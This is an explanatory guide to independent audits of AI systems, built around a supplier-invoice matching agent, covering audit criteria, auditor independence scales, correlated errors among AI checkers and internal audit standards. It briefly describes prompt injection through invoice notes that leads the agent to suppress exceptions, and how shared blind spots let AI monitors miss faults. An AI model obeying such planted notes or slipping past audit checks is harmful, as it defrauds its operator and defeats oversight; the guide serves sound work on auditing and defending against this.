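# Independent audit of AI systems in use: internal audit, third-party assessors and verification of vendor logs

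## What a request for an independent audit asks for

In an independent audit of an AI system, someone whom the audited party does not control compares evidence with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Auditing is older in other fields. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) dates audits of how an aircraft's parts work together to the 1960s. Auditing AI is a young practice, and people still use its vocabulary loosely. Most organisations buy their AI rather than build it, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published by the British technology trade body techUK. An organisation asked for an audit therefore often does not own the system to be audited.

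Suppose a manufacturer that receives a few thousand supplier invoices a month has bought an AI agent to check them. An agent is an AI program that plans steps and operates other software without a person approving each step. This one compares every invoice with the purchase order, which records the items and prices ordered, and with the goods receipt, which records what the warehouse received. Bookkeepers call this three-way matching. If the company ordered 500 valves, the warehouse counted 480 and the supplier bills for 500, the agent flags an exception, which someone in accounts should review. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) analyses this kind of agent. In the version used here, another company built the agent and runs it on servers it controls. The manufacturer's board now asks for "an independent audit of the invoice agent", but it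 is not obvious what that request means.

### The parts of an audit

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the audit criteria are met. Most of the difficulty lies in specifying the process, the evidence and the criteria.

Criteria are the rules, claims or thresholds against which an auditor judges. They can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. Without them an auditor can offer only an opinion, and even with them a lot depends on which ones are chosen. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found racial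 disparities in the tool's false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk whatever the defendant's group. Both sides used the same data but disagreed about the criterion. Similarly, nobody can say that the invoice agent matched wrongly until somebody writes down whether a price difference of 1% counts as a match.

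For an auditor, evidence is information that bears on the criteria and that the auditor can verify. A sample of 300 invoices that a person has matched again by hand qualifies, but a vendor's brochure promising 99% accuracy does not qualify by itself. Whether there is anything to verify depends partly on how the system was built. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses the word "auditability" to mean that the system's data, decisions and processes are available, accessible and traceable. It lists patchy documentation and poor logging among the usual reasons AI audits run into problems.

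Assurance is the degree of confidence a reader is entitled to have in a conclusion. The accountants' definition, in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), published by Australia's ethics board for the profession, specifies that this confidence is meant for users "other than the responsible party". A check that only the head of accounts payable reads may be useful to that person, but it gives the board no assurance. Because confidence comes in degrees, a reader learns little from the word "audited" alone.

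The last element is the mandate, the written authority that defines what the auditor may examine, what access they have and whom they report to. An internal auditor gets this mandate from the board, while an outside firm gets it from its engagement contract. Neither mandate can grant access to things the manufacturer does not control. For those, the manufacturer needs a right to audit in its contract with the vendor.

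### Four things that go by the same name

Davis and colleagues quote a 2021 complaint that the meaning of "audit" in AI "has become ambiguous", and little has happened since to fix it. Monitoring, testing, certification and impact assessment are all called audits, but an organisation can pay for any of them without getting an actual audit.

Monitoring is continuous observation of a system in operation, usually by the people who run it. Suppose the agent normally flags 3% of invoices and the rate drops one week to 0.5%. A monitor raises an alarm. An auditor later checks whether anyone had set a sensible threshold, whether the alarm reached a person, and what that person did. Monitoring and auditing can overlap. Vadlamani and colleagues want to treat auditing as continuous statistical monitoring because data, users and models keep changing after a system goes live. They are right that a one-time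 audit soon goes out of date, but measurements become an audit only when someone independent compares them with criteria and signs a conclusion.

Testing produces evidence, for example by feeding an AI agent a doctored invoice and recording what happens. An auditor can run tests or rely on tests that others ran, but can't draw a conclusion from the results until someone has specified what result would be good enough. It also matters who does the testing. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that "evaluation" is a better word than "audit" when a product team checks its own product.

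Certification is a decision to issue a certificate, which is only as reliable as the examination behind it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards for cloud computing and now AI, runs a certification programme called STAR for AI. According to Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, an organisation reaches Level 1 by submitting its own answers to a questionnaire and Level 2 by passing a third party's audit. A buyer who sees "STAR for AI" on a vendor's website should therefore find out which level it is. The scope of the standard also matters. Bregkou compares the Alliance's 247 control objectives with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and finds 104 that AIUC-1 does not cover at all. By design, AIUC-1 leaves 97 of these to older certificates, including physical security, staff vetting and business continuity. This is reasonable if the buyer also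 asks for the older certificates.

An impact assessment covers what a system may do to people. The management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has separate controls for assessing effects on individuals and groups and effects on society, as a crosswalk by the US standards institute NIST shows. Organisations mostly carry out such assessments themselves. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US federal agency NTIA, counts them as self-assessments, which are often the starting point for an independent evaluation but "unlikely to be sufficient" alone. An auditor can check that the manufacturer made an impact assessment and acted on it, but the assessment does not show that the agent matches invoices correctly.

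### Who is involved

The manufacturer is the user organisation because it uses the system in its own work. The EU AI Act calls such an organisation the deployer. The vendor is the company that builds, hosts or controls the agent.

The vendor usually relies on other companies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a catalogue of security controls for AI, divides the supply side into four roles. A model provider trains the underlying model. An orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to business software, an application provider builds the product that people use, and a cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure. The invoice agent's vendor might be an application provider that rents the model, platform and infrastructure from three other companies. The manufacturer would then depend on three companies with which it has no contract, and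 perhaps on some whose names it does not know.

Davis and colleagues illustrate the risk of this dependence with Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Its only recourse was a Google Form. Examining how well the model worked would not have revealed that risk.

ISO calls whoever requests an audit the audit client, and the organisation that undergoes it the auditee. Some people the system affects are neither, such as a small supplier whose correct invoice sits in the exceptions queue for six weeks, or the clerk who answers the supplier's phone calls. NTIA recommends that an audit examine whether the organisation sought out and used the views of workers, consumers and other people with a stake, which nobody in the arrangement otherwise has a particular reason to ask for.

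### Auditing the system and auditing its use

An audit of the agent examines the model, instructions, safeguards and surrounding software that the vendor made. An audit of the manufacturer's use examines the settings the manufacturer chose, the staff it trained, the access it granted and how it handles exceptions the agent raises. A clean report on the agent does not rule out serious failures in how the manufacturer uses it, or vice versa.

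Suppose the agent matches invoices without error, but someone in accounts has set the price tolerance at 20% to keep the queue short. Overcharges of 15% then pass, and even the most thorough audit of the vendor's product would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the setting. Or suppose the settings are sensible and the staff diligent, but the agent follows instructions that a supplier has typed into the notes field. A review of the manufacturer's procedures would miss that. Finally, the connection to the warehouse system may deliver goods receipts a day late, which makes the matches wrong even though the agent and the manufacturer's procedures each work as designed.

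Existing methods focus heavily on the model. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treated how systems fit together as central to an audit. They propose a rule from aerospace that evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They open with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes to control software released without adequate review and to pilots' lack of training in countering its errors, a cause outside the software itself.

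The control on independent assessments in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix covers different things depending on a company's role. For every role, it reads, in full: "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* applies it to the model's lifecycle and infrastructure. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, which covers whoever builds the product, applies it to the application's user-facing and back-end components. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), which covers companies like the manufacturer, applies it to the customer's own usage, including its configurations and its handling of third-party risks. Three companies, one in each role, could therefore truthfully report that they had met the control even if their audits did not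 overlap at all.

### Who asks, and how loosely

The most formal requests come from legislators. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and Verma and colleagues explain that in some cases an outside body designated by a member state carries it out. That duty falls mainly on suppliers. An organisation that uses AI systems is more likely to find the request in a contract or questionnaire. techUK reports that investors now require evidence of assurance in their due diligence, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that procurement teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. Boards also ask, sometimes because one of these parties has asked them.

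Few people who call for an independent audit define what they want. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to the British government's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI, which recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and logging that makes a system auditable. The toolkit does not specify how independent these people must be or how much a log proves.

The Alliance's matrix is more detailed than most requests for an independent audit. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. The guidelines for AI customers, released in June 2026, describe what auditors should look for under the control on independent assessments. The customer should conduct or commission independent audits of its own use of AI rather than rely solely on the provider's audits. A board committee or similar body should oversee the work, so that the people who manage the AI systems cannot influence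 it, and there should be documented evidence of an assessment at least once a year.

That is a real improvement on "get it audited". It still leaves the manufacturer with a good deal to decide:

- "Conduct or commission" allows the manufacturer's own staff to do the audit, or an outside firm. The Alliance expresses no preference.
- The control refers to "relevant standards" and the guidelines leave the customer to draw up the list. The customer therefore has a large say in the criteria by which its auditor will judge it.
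- A yearly audit may describe an agent that no longer exists, if the vendor swaps the model in March. Under a neighbouring control the Alliance has auditors ask how the customer keeps up its assurance when providers update or retrain their models, but it sets no deadline.
- Another control calls for a recurring process to audit suppliers, covering matters such as a model's accuracy and the provider's encryption. This goes well beyond the customer's own usage, and a mid-sized manufacturer may find that its vendor will not cooperate.

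Two documents that the Cloud Security Alliance released on the same day disagree about what customers should do. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells customers how to put each control into practice. For independent assessments, its only customer-specific instruction is to review the assessments the provider has obtained, look for gaps and raise concerns. A manufacturer that did only this would fail the companion document's check against relying solely on provider audits. The disagreement probably arose because different teams drafted the documents, rather than because the Alliance has two policies. When the Alliance put the draft *AICM Auditing Guidelines* out for review, it described the auditing steps as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. Still, it is safer to plan for the stricter reading, since that is the one an auditor will have.

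### Three routes, and four questions from the board

The manufacturer can answer the request in one or more of three ways. It can assign the work to its internal audit function, which examines the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. It can hire a third-party assessor, an outside body that audits, certifies or tests the system or the controls around it. Or it can verify the vendor's logs by checking the records that the agent's system keeps of its own activity against expectations and other records.

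These labels do not correspond exactly to the older terms first-, second- and third-party audit. ISO calls an audit on behalf of the organisation itself a first-party audit, even if an outsider performs it, and an audit of a supplier on a customer's behalf a second-party audit. If the manufacturer hires a consultancy to examine the manufacturer's accounts department, the consultancy is a third-party assessor in the sense used here, but its work is a first-party audit in ISO's sense. It is worth checking which sense a contract uses.

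The best route depends on what the board wants to know, which a request for "an independent audit of the invoice agent" does not specify. The board might want to know any of four things, three of which build on faults that Ghanem and Al-Bander work through for their own agent.

1. **Does the agent catch what it should?** It might pass a duplicate invoice on which someone has changed the payee's details. It might also hold up hundreds of correct invoices, which costs money and goodwill. The manufacturer has the invoices, orders and receipts, so it can have a sample matched again without help from the vendor.
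2. **Can an outsider steer it?** A supplier could put a sentence in an invoice note that the agent takes as an instruction, so that it suppresses an exception. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Ordinary invoices will rarely reveal the weakness. Someone has to plant hostile ones, preferably with the vendor's permission.
3. **Is the record of exceptions true?** A person with sufficient access could alter the log after the event and remove an embarrassing flag. The log is on the vendor's side, and reading it more carefully will not show what somebody has taken out.
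4. **Does the company handle the agent properly?** The board may want to know who set the price tolerance, who clears exceptions and how fast, whether anyone hears about it when the vendor changes the model, and whether a person outside the project has the power to switch the agent off. Most of the answers are in the manufacturer's own files and in the heads of its own staff.

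## What makes an audit independent

An auditor is independent of a party to the extent that the party does not control, pay or instruct it. An auditor can therefore be independent of one party but not another. The manufacturer's internal auditors are independent of the invoice agent's vendor, which neither employs nor pays them. Their independence from the manufacturer's own accounts department depends on who sets their budget and who can dismiss them.

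People also call an auditor independent when they mean fair, or expert, or well informed. An audit needs those qualities too, along with access to the evidence and a mandate, but any one of the five can turn up without the others. Here are five people who might look at the invoice agent:

- A newspaper columnist with no tie to the manufacturer or the vendor has independence. The columnist has attacked office automation for years, cannot read a purchase order, has seen none of the records and has no commission from anybody.
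- A junior clerk in accounts has objectivity, a judgement that bias, conflicts of interest and pressure do not distort. The clerk answers to the manager who chose the agent, has never tested software, cannot open the log and has no authority to review anything.
- A former engineer of the vendor has competence, having designed the matching rules. The engineer still owns shares in the vendor, will not hear a word against the design, lost the login on leaving and has no engagement.
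- An IT administrator has access, with passwords to every system involved. The administrator works for the head of accounts, badly wants the project to succeed, knows little about invoices or AI and has no instruction to audit.
- The head of accounts payable has a mandate, because the board passed a resolution naming that person as reviewer. The reviewer's bonus depends on the agent's savings, the reviewer made up their mind long ago and has no audit training, and the vendor will not open its servers.

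None of them could produce an audit that the board should rely on. Hiring an outsider provides at most the one quality the columnist has, and the audit still needs the other four.

### Independence as a yes-or-no question

The international code of ethics for accountants (IESBA, 2025) treats objectivity and professional competence as separate principles and divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that nothing compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's judgement had been compromised.

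The code lists five kinds of threat. An audit firm faces a self-interest threat if it hopes to sell the manufacturer more work, a self-review threat if its own consultants set the agent's price tolerance, and an advocacy threat if it has promoted the agent on the manufacturer's behalf. It faces a familiarity threat if the same partner has visited the same finance director for ten years, and an intimidation threat if the manufacturer hints that the firm may lose the contract. The firm must judge whether each threat is at an "acceptable level" and, if one is not, remove the cause, apply safeguards or turn down the job.

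Ghanem and Al-Bander say that the professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. This is slightly unfair, since an accountant who follows the code weighs how serious each threat is. But the accountant must still reach a yes or a no, and the threats do come from people and money. Self-review, for instance, covers an earlier judgement by the accountant or a colleague, but not obviously an auditing tool that runs on the same AI model as the system it checks.

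Engineers graded independence long before there were AI agents to audit. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence, and describes four arrangements that provide these to different degrees. For technical independence, a review team should use its own tools and run extra tests on any it has to share with the developers, so that common tools "do not mask errors". In industrial safety, Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces a table from the standard IEC 61508 in which the minimum independence required of an assessor rises with the safety level the system needs, from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation.

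### Three parts, each on a scale

Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposal for AI agents also has three parts: principal independence (who controls the auditor), substrate independence (which components the auditor and the system share) and evidence independence (who could have altered the evidence). They grade each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the system | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
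|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model family and version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator, the host or the vendor, because the vendor keeps the logs |
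| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee engages and pays | At most a cloud provider; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Nobody after sealing, though the vendor could have invented the record beforehand |
| 3 | An auditor that another party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component at all; the data also arrive by a separate route, and others can verify the components | Only someone able to defeat the hardware or cryptography that vouches for how the record arose |

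Two rules keep an auditor from grading too generously. If the vendor will not disclose what its agent runs on, the score in the middle column cannot go above 1, because "unknown is not independent". The evidence gets the grade of the weakest record that the conclusion rests on, so one unprotected spreadsheet can lower the grade even if all the other records are sealed logs. The evidence grade covers only tampering, not completeness, so a sealed log can get a high grade even if it is missing half the month's invoices.

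The middle column covers AI tools used in auditing, not human reviewers. If the manufacturer's staff match 300 invoices again by hand, they share no model, safeguards or software tools with the agent, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat that check as equivalent to grade 3. An ordinary program that applies fixed rules would get a similar grade, but it may read its data through the same connector as the agent. If the connector delivers goods receipts a day late, the program will confirm the agent's wrong matches, and so will a person who relies on the same late data.

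### Why the weakest part sets the grade

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. For example, an audit with grades of 3, 0 and 0, in the order of the table, gets 0 overall, although its average is 1.

The argument for this rule assumes that someone wants a favourable opinion the system does not deserve and can choose which part of the audit to attack. If that person controls the auditor, the auditor will sign anything, however good the evidence. If the auditing tool has the agent's blind spots, an honest auditor with an intact log will still miss what the agent missed. If that person can rewrite the log, an honest auditor with excellent tools will draw the wrong conclusion. Because strength in two parts does not make up for failure in the third, an average would overstate the assurance the audit gives.

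This is convincing when the board wants to know whether anyone has doctored the record of exceptions, but less so when nobody is trying to deceive. If the board only wants to know how many ordinary duplicates the agent lets through, a log that the vendor could have altered but had no motive to alter is still decent evidence, and a grade of 1 is too low.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

The middle column matters because two checkers that fail on the same cases are worth little more than one. Let the agent miss a certain kind of fault with probability pA, and let an AI auditing tool miss it with probability pB. If the misses are unrelated, both happen with probability pA·pB. If they tend to coincide, a correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how strongly, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always, and the chance that both miss the fault is

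pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The square root is there because an event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Multiplying the correlation by the two standard deviations gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the joint probability exceeds what it would be if the events were independent.

Suppose each misses 10% of faults. Then pA·pB is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. Out of 1,000 faulty invoices the agent lets 100 through, and the tool gets a second look at those:

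- At ρ = 0 it catches 90 of them. Ten get past both, or 1%.
- At ρ = 0.4375, which Ghanem and Al-Bander round to 0.44, it catches about 51. Some 49 get past both, or 4.94%.
- At ρ = 1 it catches none. All 100 get past both, or 10%, and the manufacturer has paid for a second opinion that was a copy of the first.

The tool's own miss rate is 10% in all three situations, so a buyer who looks only at its accuracy cannot tell which one applies.

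Adding more tools helps less when their verdicts are correlated. If every pair among n tools has correlation ρ, together they are equivalent to n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent tools, meaning that the average of their verdicts is as steady as the average from that many independent tools. The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 a thousand tools are equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

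The figure of 0.4375 goes back to an experiment with nine AI models from seven model families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave the models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label was treated as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When the task was to choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

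The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine judges with the same individual error patterns but unrelated errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, so an auditor should not rely heavily on agreement among several AI tools.

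Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate ρ = 0.4375 from the rounded figure that nine judges are worth two independent votes. Kohli measured ρ directly as 0.391, which would lower the chance of a joint miss in the invoice example from 4.94% to 4.5%, a minor difference. It is less certain that either number applies to audits. The judges were labelling sentences and ranking answers, not looking for altered payee details, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer "indicative, not established". The panel also included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, and Kohli allows that later models may be less alike.

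People share blind spots too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same sentence tasks were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the models.

### External auditors who are not independent, and insiders who are

Verma and colleagues report a common view that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent, while audits by independent third parties yield objective reports. This is probably an accurate description of how people react, but it is an unreliable rule for choosing an auditor, because an internal audit can be credible and a third-party audit can lack objectivity.

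In most third-party audits of algorithms today, the auditee pays an outside firm, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. This arrangement scores 2 for control of the auditor. If the vendor hires such a firm, and the firm checks the invoice agent with an AI tool built on the same model and connected through the same software, using logs that the vendor keeps, the result is (2, 0, 1) and the overall grade is 0, even if the firm's staff are scrupulous. The control score also depends on who is being audited. If the manufacturer pays the same firm to examine the vendor, the score can be 3, because the vendor is not paying, provided the contract gives the firm enforceable access. If the manufacturer then asks the firm to examine the manufacturer's own accounts department, the score drops back to 2.

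An internal audit team that reports to the board does not fit the scale well. Grade 1 is a second team in the same reporting line and grade 2 is a separate organisation. This team is neither, though Ghanem and Al-Bander give internal audit a 1. The National Research Council made finer distinctions in 1993. It found that a team inside the developer's company keeps some independence if it reports to a different level of management, but that a shared corporate culture leaves it prone to errors of omission. Its most independent category even included teams from the customer's own organisation that report to a part of it not involved in the development.

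The Council also found that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme, because it reported to the centre's director. It was not financially independent, because the programme provided part of its funding for this work. The manufacturer's board could check for the same flaw in its own company, where the finance director may both run accounts payable and approve the internal auditors' budget. The US Air Force told the Council that distance also had a drawback, since findings arrived later the further a review team was from the developers.

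An internal team with good tools and evidence can get a higher grade than an external firm. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare an internal team scored (1, 3, 3), which uses separate technology and hardware-attested records, with an external firm scored (2, 0, 2), which uses a model from the same family as the auditee's. The internal team's grade is 1 and the external firm's is 0. In their model, the internal team also detects far more.

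A regulator's auditor gets the top mark for control. If that auditor uses entirely separate tools but reads the vendor's ordinary logs, the audit is (3, 3, 1) and its grade is 1. If nobody protected the log when the agent wrote it, the vendor's staff could have deleted an exception last month, and a legal power to demand the log would not recover it. If the regulator's auditor instead runs the vendor's own model and relies on the agent's reports about itself, the grade is 0.

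### A rule that does not say how much

The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, asks for independence but leaves the degree open. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, multiply the two scores, and choose treatments to reduce the risk. For poor accuracy, the toolkit suggests adversarial testing by "external experts independent from the AI project team". For bias, it suggests that separate people, also independent of the project team, run tests and evaluations to counter implicit biases, groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy.

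Both suggestions are sensible, but a colleague at the next desk who is not on the project would satisfy the wording on bias, and so would a team that runs its tests with an AI tool from the same model family as the system. Loyalty to the project and sunk costs would not bias the tool, but it could well have the same blind spots as the system, and the toolkit's list of reasons does not cover shared blind spots.

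The gap can change a risk score. Suppose a department rates the risk that its agent wrongly suppresses exceptions at 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, giving a score of 16. It commissions independent testing, the testers find nothing, and the department lowers the likelihood to 2 and the score to 8. If the testers' tool missed the same faults as the agent, the actual risk has barely changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander would have the team write the three grades next to each such treatment, which would mean adding "three integers". However, the toolkit is presented as a starting point and its treatments as illustrative, and most of it is self-assessment that needs no auditor.

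### Objections to the scales

A 2 for control may not represent the same strength as a 2 for evidence. The scales are ordinal, so they rank levels without measuring the distance between them, and nobody has calibrated them against each other. Suppose someone split grade 2 for control into firms on a first engagement and firms that have worked for the auditee for years. Every level above would move up by one, and some audits would get a new overall grade although nothing about them had changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that taking the minimum makes sense only if equal numbers stand for comparable strength. They treat this as a requirement for the scales and don't claim to have proved that it holds.

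They answer that a report should publish all three grades and treat the overall one as a summary. They also suggest minimums of (1, 1, 1) for low-risk systems, (2, 2, 2) for high-risk ones and (3, 2, 3) where safety is critical, but describe these as placeholders. Setting proper thresholds would require planting known faults in agents and counting the faults that auditors at each grade catch. Only one outside group has applied the scales so far, a verification company that graded its own published records and gave itself a 2 for control. The assessment's author pointed out that a grade a company awards itself is a grade-0 claim.

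The minimum also discards information. The inside team at (1, 3, 3) and the regulator's auditor at (3, 3, 1) both get a 1, yet the team would notice a rewritten log and the auditor would not. Ghanem and Al-Bander defend the minimum by comparing it with other ways of combining the grades. For all 64 possible combinations, they checked each method against the worst-case assurance predicted by their own model, using parameter values they chose rather than measured. The average gave an audit too much credit in 92.2% of combinations and the minimum in 26.6%. Multiplying the three grades did so in only 15.6%, but gave too little credit in 34.4%, against 23.4% for the minimum. Averaging is therefore a bad idea, and the main reason to prefer the minimum to multiplication is that it shows readers which part of the audit needs fixing. Ghanem and Al-Bander advise against using the minimum to estimate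 how many faults an audit will find on average.

A more serious objection is that misses can coincide without any shared component. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Kohli's data also support the objection. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.603. Pairs from the same company had correlations only 0.047 higher on average than pairs from different ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose values for their model that imply a much wider gap, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.68 at grade 1 and 0.44 at grade 2. Kohli had only two same-company pairs, and neither matched a model with itself, so the data do not show what happens at grade 0. They do suggest that a manufacturer gains less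 than the scale implies by switching its auditing tool to another vendor.

Kohli tested whether the models' errors coincide because some items are hard for everybody. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human labellers, explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main task, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. The models seem to fail on the same items for reasons particular to them. Similar training data is an obvious possible cause. It would be a kind of shared component, but not one that a customer can look up.

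Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that their model only assumes zero correlation between reviewers that share nothing. Because that assumption may not hold, grade 3 requires a check with fixed rules rather than more models from more vendors. For the invoice agent, the check could be a short program that compares the three quantities and always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

The reason AI systems miss the same faults matters to anyone considering buying a third or fourth AI checker. If the cause is a shared component, some faults will get past every checker that has it. In the invoice example, the chance that all the systems miss a fault is then 4.94% with two systems, counting the agent itself, 4.65% with three and 4.64% with nine, so the extra checkers add almost nothing. If the cause is that some faults are harder to detect than others, the chance is the same 4.94% with two systems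 but falls to 3.20% with three and 0.94% with nine. Results from two systems fit both explanations equally well, so the manufacturer would have to test at least three on the same planted faults to find out which is right.

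## Audit by the organisation's own internal audit function

Internal auditors work for the manufacturer, so they can claim independence only from the managers who chose the invoice agent and now run it. The rules meant to secure that independence are in the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international association with more than 265,000 members. The standards took effect in January 2025 and cover anyone who does internal audit work, including outside firms under contract.

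### Where the independence comes from

The auditors' mandate is a written charter, approved by the board, that sets out their authority, the types of work they do and their reporting lines. The board and senior managers are also supposed to secure the auditors' unrestricted access to data, records, staff and premises. With that access, an auditor can look up who changed the agent's price tolerance without needing the head of accounts to agree.

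The head of internal audit, whom the IIA calls the chief audit executive, reports to the board and, on administrative matters, usually to a manager, preferably the chief executive. The board authorises the audit executive's appointment and removal, approves the audit plan and budget, and should meet the audit executive at least once a year without managers present. The IIA's example of a bad arrangement is a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer runs.

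Pay is a weak point because the board only has to give senior managers "input" on the chief audit executive's evaluation and salary. Managers whose projects come up for audit may therefore decide the auditor's raise. The IIA does warn against judging auditors mainly by feedback from the managers they audit, or by savings in the area they audit. A board that wants more protection can set the salary itself.

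Companies often give the chief audit executive other jobs too. If the manufacturer's chief audit executive also runs its AI risk programme, the audit charter must record that role and the safeguards. Someone else must then audit the programme, such as an outside firm that reports separately to the board. If the role is temporary, the outside audit continues for 12 months after the executive gives it up.

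A similar rule covers individual auditors. The IIA presumes that auditors are not objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, so a clerk who moves from accounts to internal audit in March should not audit the invoice agent until the following March. If the audit team advised on the price tolerance when the organisation introduced the agent, the chief audit executive must confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and choose the staff accordingly, but there is no fixed waiting period. This seems too lenient. People are often reluctant to report that a setting they recommended was a mistake, and it would be safer to apply the 12 months to advisers as well.

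At least every five years, a qualified outsider must review the internal audit function, or validate the function's review of itself, and send the results directly to the board. Staff from another department or a parent company do not count as outsiders. Two companies cannot review each other, although three or more may review one another in rotation. Five years is a long interval for AI. A function that received a good rating in 2024, before the company had any AI agents, may not have another review until 2029.

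### The three lines

The IIA places internal audit in the three lines model, known until 2020 as the Three Lines of Defense. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines Model*, the first line manages outcomes, the second advises, oversees and challenges, and the third, internal audit, gives the board independent assurance. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a new version of the model, published on 8 July 2026 and addressed mainly to boards. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, found no material difference between this version and the 2020 one.

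At the manufacturer, the first line consists of the accounts staff who use the agent and the administrator who keeps its connections working. The second line includes a risk manager who approves new AI tools and gets the alarm when the exception rate drops. Internal audit examines both lines, checking whether accounts staff clear exceptions properly and whether the risk manager would notice if they did not.

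People often mistake a second-line review for an audit. The risk manager is outside the project team, which would satisfy the wording of the British government's toolkit, but reports to management and originally approved the tool.

The IIA also accepts that a chief audit executive may take on second-line duties, with safeguards, though Protecht sees some tension between this and the independence at the core of the Three Lines Model. The temptation to combine the roles is strong in a mid-sized company, where the internal auditor may be the only person who has read up on AI governance. But somebody else will then have to audit every rule that auditor writes for the use of AI agents.

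### An internal audit of the invoice agent, step by step

The auditor first needs a list of the AI systems in use. The IT department's list is a start, but it will probably omit subscriptions bought on a company card and AI features added in updates to existing software. Comparing the list with payments to software suppliers will find some of these.

**Risk ranking.** The IIA requires the audit plan to be based on a risk assessment of the whole organisation, carried out at least once a year. The invoice agent will rank well above a tool that drafts meeting notes, because it has a part in nearly every supplier payment and is an obvious target for fraud. A chief audit executive who leaves a high-risk system out of the plan must tell the board why.

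**Criteria.** Auditors must use management's criteria if these are adequate. For example, if the purchasing policy requires a person to review any price difference above 2% and somebody has set the tolerance at 20%, that is a finding. A simple compliance check would pass the same setting if the policy itself said 20%, so the IIA also has auditors judge the criteria and, if they are inadequate, settle on better ones with the board or senior managers.

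**Design of controls.** Next the auditor lists each risk beside the control meant to contain it, and considers whether the control would work if everyone followed it. For instance, when a supplier's bank details change, the procedure may require the clerk to phone the supplier to confirm. If the clerk takes the number from the invoice, the control is useless, because a fraudster who forged the invoice would also have chosen the phone number. The auditor can find this flaw by reading the procedure carefully once, without any testing.

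Staff may not follow even a sound procedure, so the auditor needs evidence that the controls operated. The auditor sits with a clerk who is clearing exceptions, then draws 40 exceptions cleared in the past quarter and looks for signs that someone compared the documents. If 31 of the 40 were open for less than ten seconds, the review is a formality. The IIA treats information as more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or when a second source supports it. The auditor should therefore extract the history of tolerance changes personally rather than accept a screenshot from accounts. Records on the vendor's servers are harder to check and need different methods.

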